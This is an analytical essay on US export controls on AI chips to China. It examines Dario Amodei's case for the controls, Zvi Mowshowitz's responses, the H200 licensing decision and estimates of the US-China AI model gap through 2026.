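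The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. It is at least as capable as the H100, which the government had restricted since 2022, and has the same processing power. The H20 had less than a sixth of that power. Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would license H200 sales, after a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. The formal rule followed in January 2026. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Mowshowitz opposed the policy, calling the sales unwise and unpopular.

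Few of the chips reached China at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal". Deliveries then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. In November, Nvidia announced without explanation that it had stopped shipping H200s.

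Mowshowitz's forecast was right only in a narrow sense. The United States kept the controls and still bans sales of Blackwell chips to China, but it weakened them more than he had expected Trump to accept. He had reasoned that admiration for DeepSeek would not lead Trump to allow chip sales, but Trump allowed them for the sake of trade relations and after lobbying by Nvidia. It is hard to say how much the decision hurt America's lead, because Beijing turned most of the chips away.

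In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those centres are. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Brookings and the Foundation for American Innovation had both identified rented chips as a gap in January 2025. Brookings cited the gap as a reason to doubt the controls, while the Foundation used it to argue for extending them. The gap stayed open to DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals for almost two more years.

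## Amodei's case for tighter controls and Mowshowitz's response

Amodei was asking for tighter chip controls before most people had heard of DeepSeek. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal on 6 January 2025, he and Pottinger predicted that AI from the leading laboratories would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. They wanted the new administration to enforce the controls, speed up data-centre construction and assess AI systems for threats to national security. When many people concluded from R1 that the controls were pointless, Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made them "even more existentially important" than a week earlier.

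### How Amodei explained DeepSeek's low costs

Amodei started from the scaling law, which he illustrated with made-up numbers. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent, and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent, so each further 20 points requires ten times the training budget.

Better methods and hardware shift the whole curve. Amodei called an improvement that halves the cost of a given result a 2x compute multiplier, so a developer who finds one can train a model that solves 40 per cent of the tasks for $5 million. He wrote that the leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. They spend the savings on smarter models. A company with $10 million and a new 2x multiplier will train the model that used to cost $20 million, which on these numbers solves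 about 46 per cent of the tasks. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given result was falling about fourfold a year, while total spending kept rising because smarter models are worth so much.

He then turned to reinforcement learning, the stage that made V3 into R1. Companies had spent so little on it that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, so for a short time anyone with a strong pretrained model could make a good reasoning model. Amodei considered V3 the real achievement. He praised its engineers' handling of the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for a model to reuse as it writes, and of "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token.

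To judge V3's price, he compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. After roughly a year of falling costs, a company should have been able to match Sonnet for about a quarter of the price. Amodei thought V3 was weaker than Sonnet by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a model of V3's quality should have cost half as much as that:

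4 × 2 = 8 times cheaper than Sonnet

V3 reportedly cost $5.6 million, and eight times that is about $45 million. If Sonnet cost less than that, V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted, which is why Amodei called it "on-trend at best".

Both factors are his own estimates, and the result depends heavily on them. In 2020 his team estimated progress in algorithms alone at 1.68x a year. At that rate V3 should have been only 3.4 times cheaper, and it would look like a real leap. But that figure left out better hardware, and the higher one has some outside support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Sonnet took 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train and V3 took 3.4 × 10^24, a ratio of 7.9, though it labels the Sonnet figure speculative. V3 was probably a good model that arrived about when one should have expected it, and the surprise was that a Chinese company made it.

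### From a million chips to a "unipolar" world

Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He expected several American companies to have that many chips, and thought the future balance of power depended on whether China would too.

Amodei wrote that if China got millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides. He feared that China could then put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and only the United States and its allies would have such AI. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei wrote that well-enforced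 export controls were the only thing that could keep China from getting the chips.

His confidence that they could work came from the scale. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips had cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price:

1,000,000 × $20,000 = $20 billion

Amodei argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide even $10 billion. In an interview with ChinaTalk a few days later, he said a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, approaching $100 billion. He did not see DeepSeek's stock of chips as proof that the controls had failed, since they were not designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands. He wanted the government to ban the H20 as well, because it is useful for inference, but not to restrict gaming consoles.

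This argument is weakest on rented computing power, which Chinese companies can use without smuggling anything. Amodei told ChinaTalk that renting worried him less for the moment, because the United States can cut off a customer instantly, but that the government would eventually have to stop large-scale renting. He also conceded that a customer keeps any model it has already trained.

### Mowshowitz's support and his alarm

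Mowshowitz had been similarly divided over Amodei's January article. In *AI #99* he agreed with all its concrete suggestions but was disappointed by the framing. He had hoped Anthropic would avoid the rhetoric about beating China, though he found Altman's version far more inflammatory.

In his warning of 29 January, Mowshowitz called racing recklessly and ending the export controls "equal and opposite" mistakes. He compared the mood behind the race to the panic over the "missile gap", the false belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than America. He feared a rush to build AGI, and then AI far beyond human ability, with no plausible plan for keeping people alive and in control. He saw lifting the controls as a surrender, and worried that companies might also publish the weights of their most powerful future models. A government can avoid both mistakes, because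 restricting China's chips does not require American companies to speed up. He also suggested easing immigration to recruit DeepSeek's engineers, though he thought Trump would not consider it.

In *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, Mowshowitz (2025) backed the export controls that Amodei's essay defended, and wrote that failing to enforce them would be a major mistake. He agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek was evidence the controls were working, and accepted most of the essay's technical analysis. But he read the essay as a call for America to race to AI that improves itself and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. He called this "jingoism" and found it especially alarming from a company founded to make AI safe.

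Amodei did not explicitly call for a race, as Mowshowitz partly conceded. He predicted that companies would keep building bigger models and asked the government to restrict China. But he presented self-improving AI as a possible source of lasting American power without discussing whether people could control it. Mowshowitz was right to object to this serious omission.

Mowshowitz also doubted that the world would have only two sides. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek might all have powerful AI, and he saw no guarantee that governments would control the companies rather than the reverse. If he is right, keeping China behind would not give the United States a unified lead, because its own companies would still be racing one another.

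Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for its safety research and for apparently choosing not to release its reasoning model. He also inferred from the essay that a much better Claude was coming soon. This was a good inference, as Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, on 24 February. The release also meant that the restraint he had praised did not last long.

### Amodei's answer about safety

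In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei made an argument about safety that is missing from the essay. He said that if America and China were level, neither would have a reason to slow down. If America were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. Companies can build a lead by working faster, but that leaves them less time to be careful. Chip controls widen the lead by slowing China, which avoids some of this trade-off.

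He also had a partial answer to American companies racing each other. Congress can bind all of them with one law, whereas no authority can bind two rival states. But this only helps if Congress passes such a law, because a two-year lead gives companies time for safety work without giving them a reason to do it. Amodei admitted that the whole approach might be futile.

The two men differed more on whether China would cooperate. DeepSeek had signed a non-binding Chinese commitment on AI safety, which Mowshowitz took as a very good sign that agreements were possible. Amodei was sceptical. He had heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when an American delegation came to discuss the subject, and he thought treaties might make things about 10 per cent safer. He said only convincing evidence that AI threatened everyone could change that, and he told people who wanted a pause that their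 first task should be to produce it.

### Whether a shortage of chips held DeepSeek back

Amodei and Mowshowitz supported the same controls but disagreed about the controls' effect so far. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American companies, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek had spent so little on V3 because it could not get more chips. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also said on ChinaTalk that the shortage had forced DeepSeek to be efficient.

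Amodei's figures support Mowshowitz's position. Amodei guessed that the main American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek's reported 50,000, or 100,000 to 150,000. But he also said that the H20 was unsuitable for training, and the SemiAnalysis estimate he was using put about 30,000 H20s among DeepSeek's chips. That left DeepSeek with 20,000 chips for pretraining, so the American companies had five to seven and a half times as many. These are outsiders' estimates, but a gap of that size would hold back any laboratory.

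Amodei had a reason to play down the chip shortage, since critics were arguing that it had made Chinese engineers better. His case for the controls did not depend on the shortage having already hurt DeepSeek. He expected the difference to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres.

### Theft, self-interest and how long a lead can last

One objection is that China could steal the first very powerful models. A contributor to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, expected China and several other countries to do so almost immediately, ending a unipolar world as soon as it began. Someone replied that the thieves would probably still lack the chips to run enough copies to compete. This supports Amodei's case because chip controls would then be useful even if security failed.

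Amodei accepted that model theft was a serious danger. He told ChinaTalk that keeping the best models from foreign governments for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from AI models used for defence. Anthropic's security was then at the second level of its scale, which was ordinary for a technology company. Only the fourth and fifth levels were meant to stop governments. He added that running a stolen model would be fairly easy, but using it to build the next one would be much harder.

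In the same LessWrong discussion, Amodei was faulted for leaving out R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained from V3 by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test considered R1-Zero more important than R1, which scored only slightly higher on their test. The omission weakens Amodei's claim that R1 was of little technical interest. It weakens his argument for controls less, because a method that needs fewer human examples still needs chips.

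Anthropic also had a commercial interest in restricting DeepSeek. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarised Amodei's position as preferring all-powerful American-owned AI to all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, complained in *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"* that Amodei was defending closed models with unpublished tests. Amodei wrote that the controls were not a way to avoid competition, and that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. His argument could still be right, but his commercial interest is a reason to discount the parts that only Anthropic could check, such as Sonnet's exact cost and its lead on internal tests.

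The most popular Chinese reply went further and denied that any lead could last. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translated an essay by a Chinese engineer, who argued that any team with enough money and skill could have reached DeepSeek's level in 2024 or 2025. AI builds on open papers and shared code, and in his view it resembles energy or cloud computing more than nuclear weapons. He thought controls might change the pace, but no country would keep AI to itself or be shut out.

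Amodei agreed with much of this. He told ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years was not feasible, and that Chinese chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. He thought this hardly mattered, because the critical period would be 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest. After that he wanted an international agreement, negotiated from a position of strength, and in the meantime he would let Chinese customers rent American models for work such as drug research. The engineer and Amodei both expected the controls to delay China, but they disagreed about whether a year or two would matter, which depends on how fast AI can improve itself.

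### The gap between American and Chinese models since

Amodei wrote that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found a similar gap from 2023 to the end of 2025, when Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

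By other measures, the gap was much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 per cent in October.

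A small percentage gap is compatible with a lag of eight months. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent, so the test could not separate them. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. The estimates in months are more useful here because Amodei's argument was about time.

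The strongest challenge to his view came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. But scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot itself published. Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

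The lag may have shortened a little. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months and listed export controls among the causes. None of these estimates comes near the two years Amodei wanted, and an eight-month lead would shrink to two months if America spent six months of it on safety.

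Amodei's forecast about reasoning models has done badly. He expected that several companies would be able to make good ones only briefly, but by December 2025 Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all had reasoning models within one point of each other on Epoch's index. All three still scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, released that April. His forecast of AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything runs to the end of 2027, so it is still open.

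### China's chips and Anthropic's later campaign

Amodei's prediction that China would fall further behind in computing power is harder to check, because no one has published a reliable count of its AI chips. American Compass' *Trump's Reversal on AI Chips Is a Historic Blunder* argued that the controls were succeeding in their aim of giving America as large a lead as possible in total computing power. Epoch's estimates for individual models also suggest a large gap in 2025:

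| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba, China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot, China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

GPT-5 took about 16 times as many operations as Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 about 120 times as many, though Epoch AI labels both American figures speculative. This fits Amodei's claim that Chinese companies would be short of chips, but fits less well with his claim that chips would decide the outcome, since Moonshot came within five points of GPT-5 with far less computing. Followers can learn from the leaders' work, and a large advantage in chips has so far given the leaders a lead of months.

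However, events did not cleanly test Amodei's policy. He had assumed that the danger was smuggling, but Washington had already approved the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. That was 12 times DeepSeek's reported stock in January 2025, and more than half of the million chips he thought would be too many to hide.

Anthropic kept pressing for stricter rules during 2025. In March, Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that the company had asked the White House to tighten the controls and oversee the testing of models for national-security risks. In December, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic and said access to advanced chips was the one point he wanted senators to remember. He also criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly to maintain and extend America's lead,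 the kind of language Mowshowitz had hoped Anthropic would avoid.
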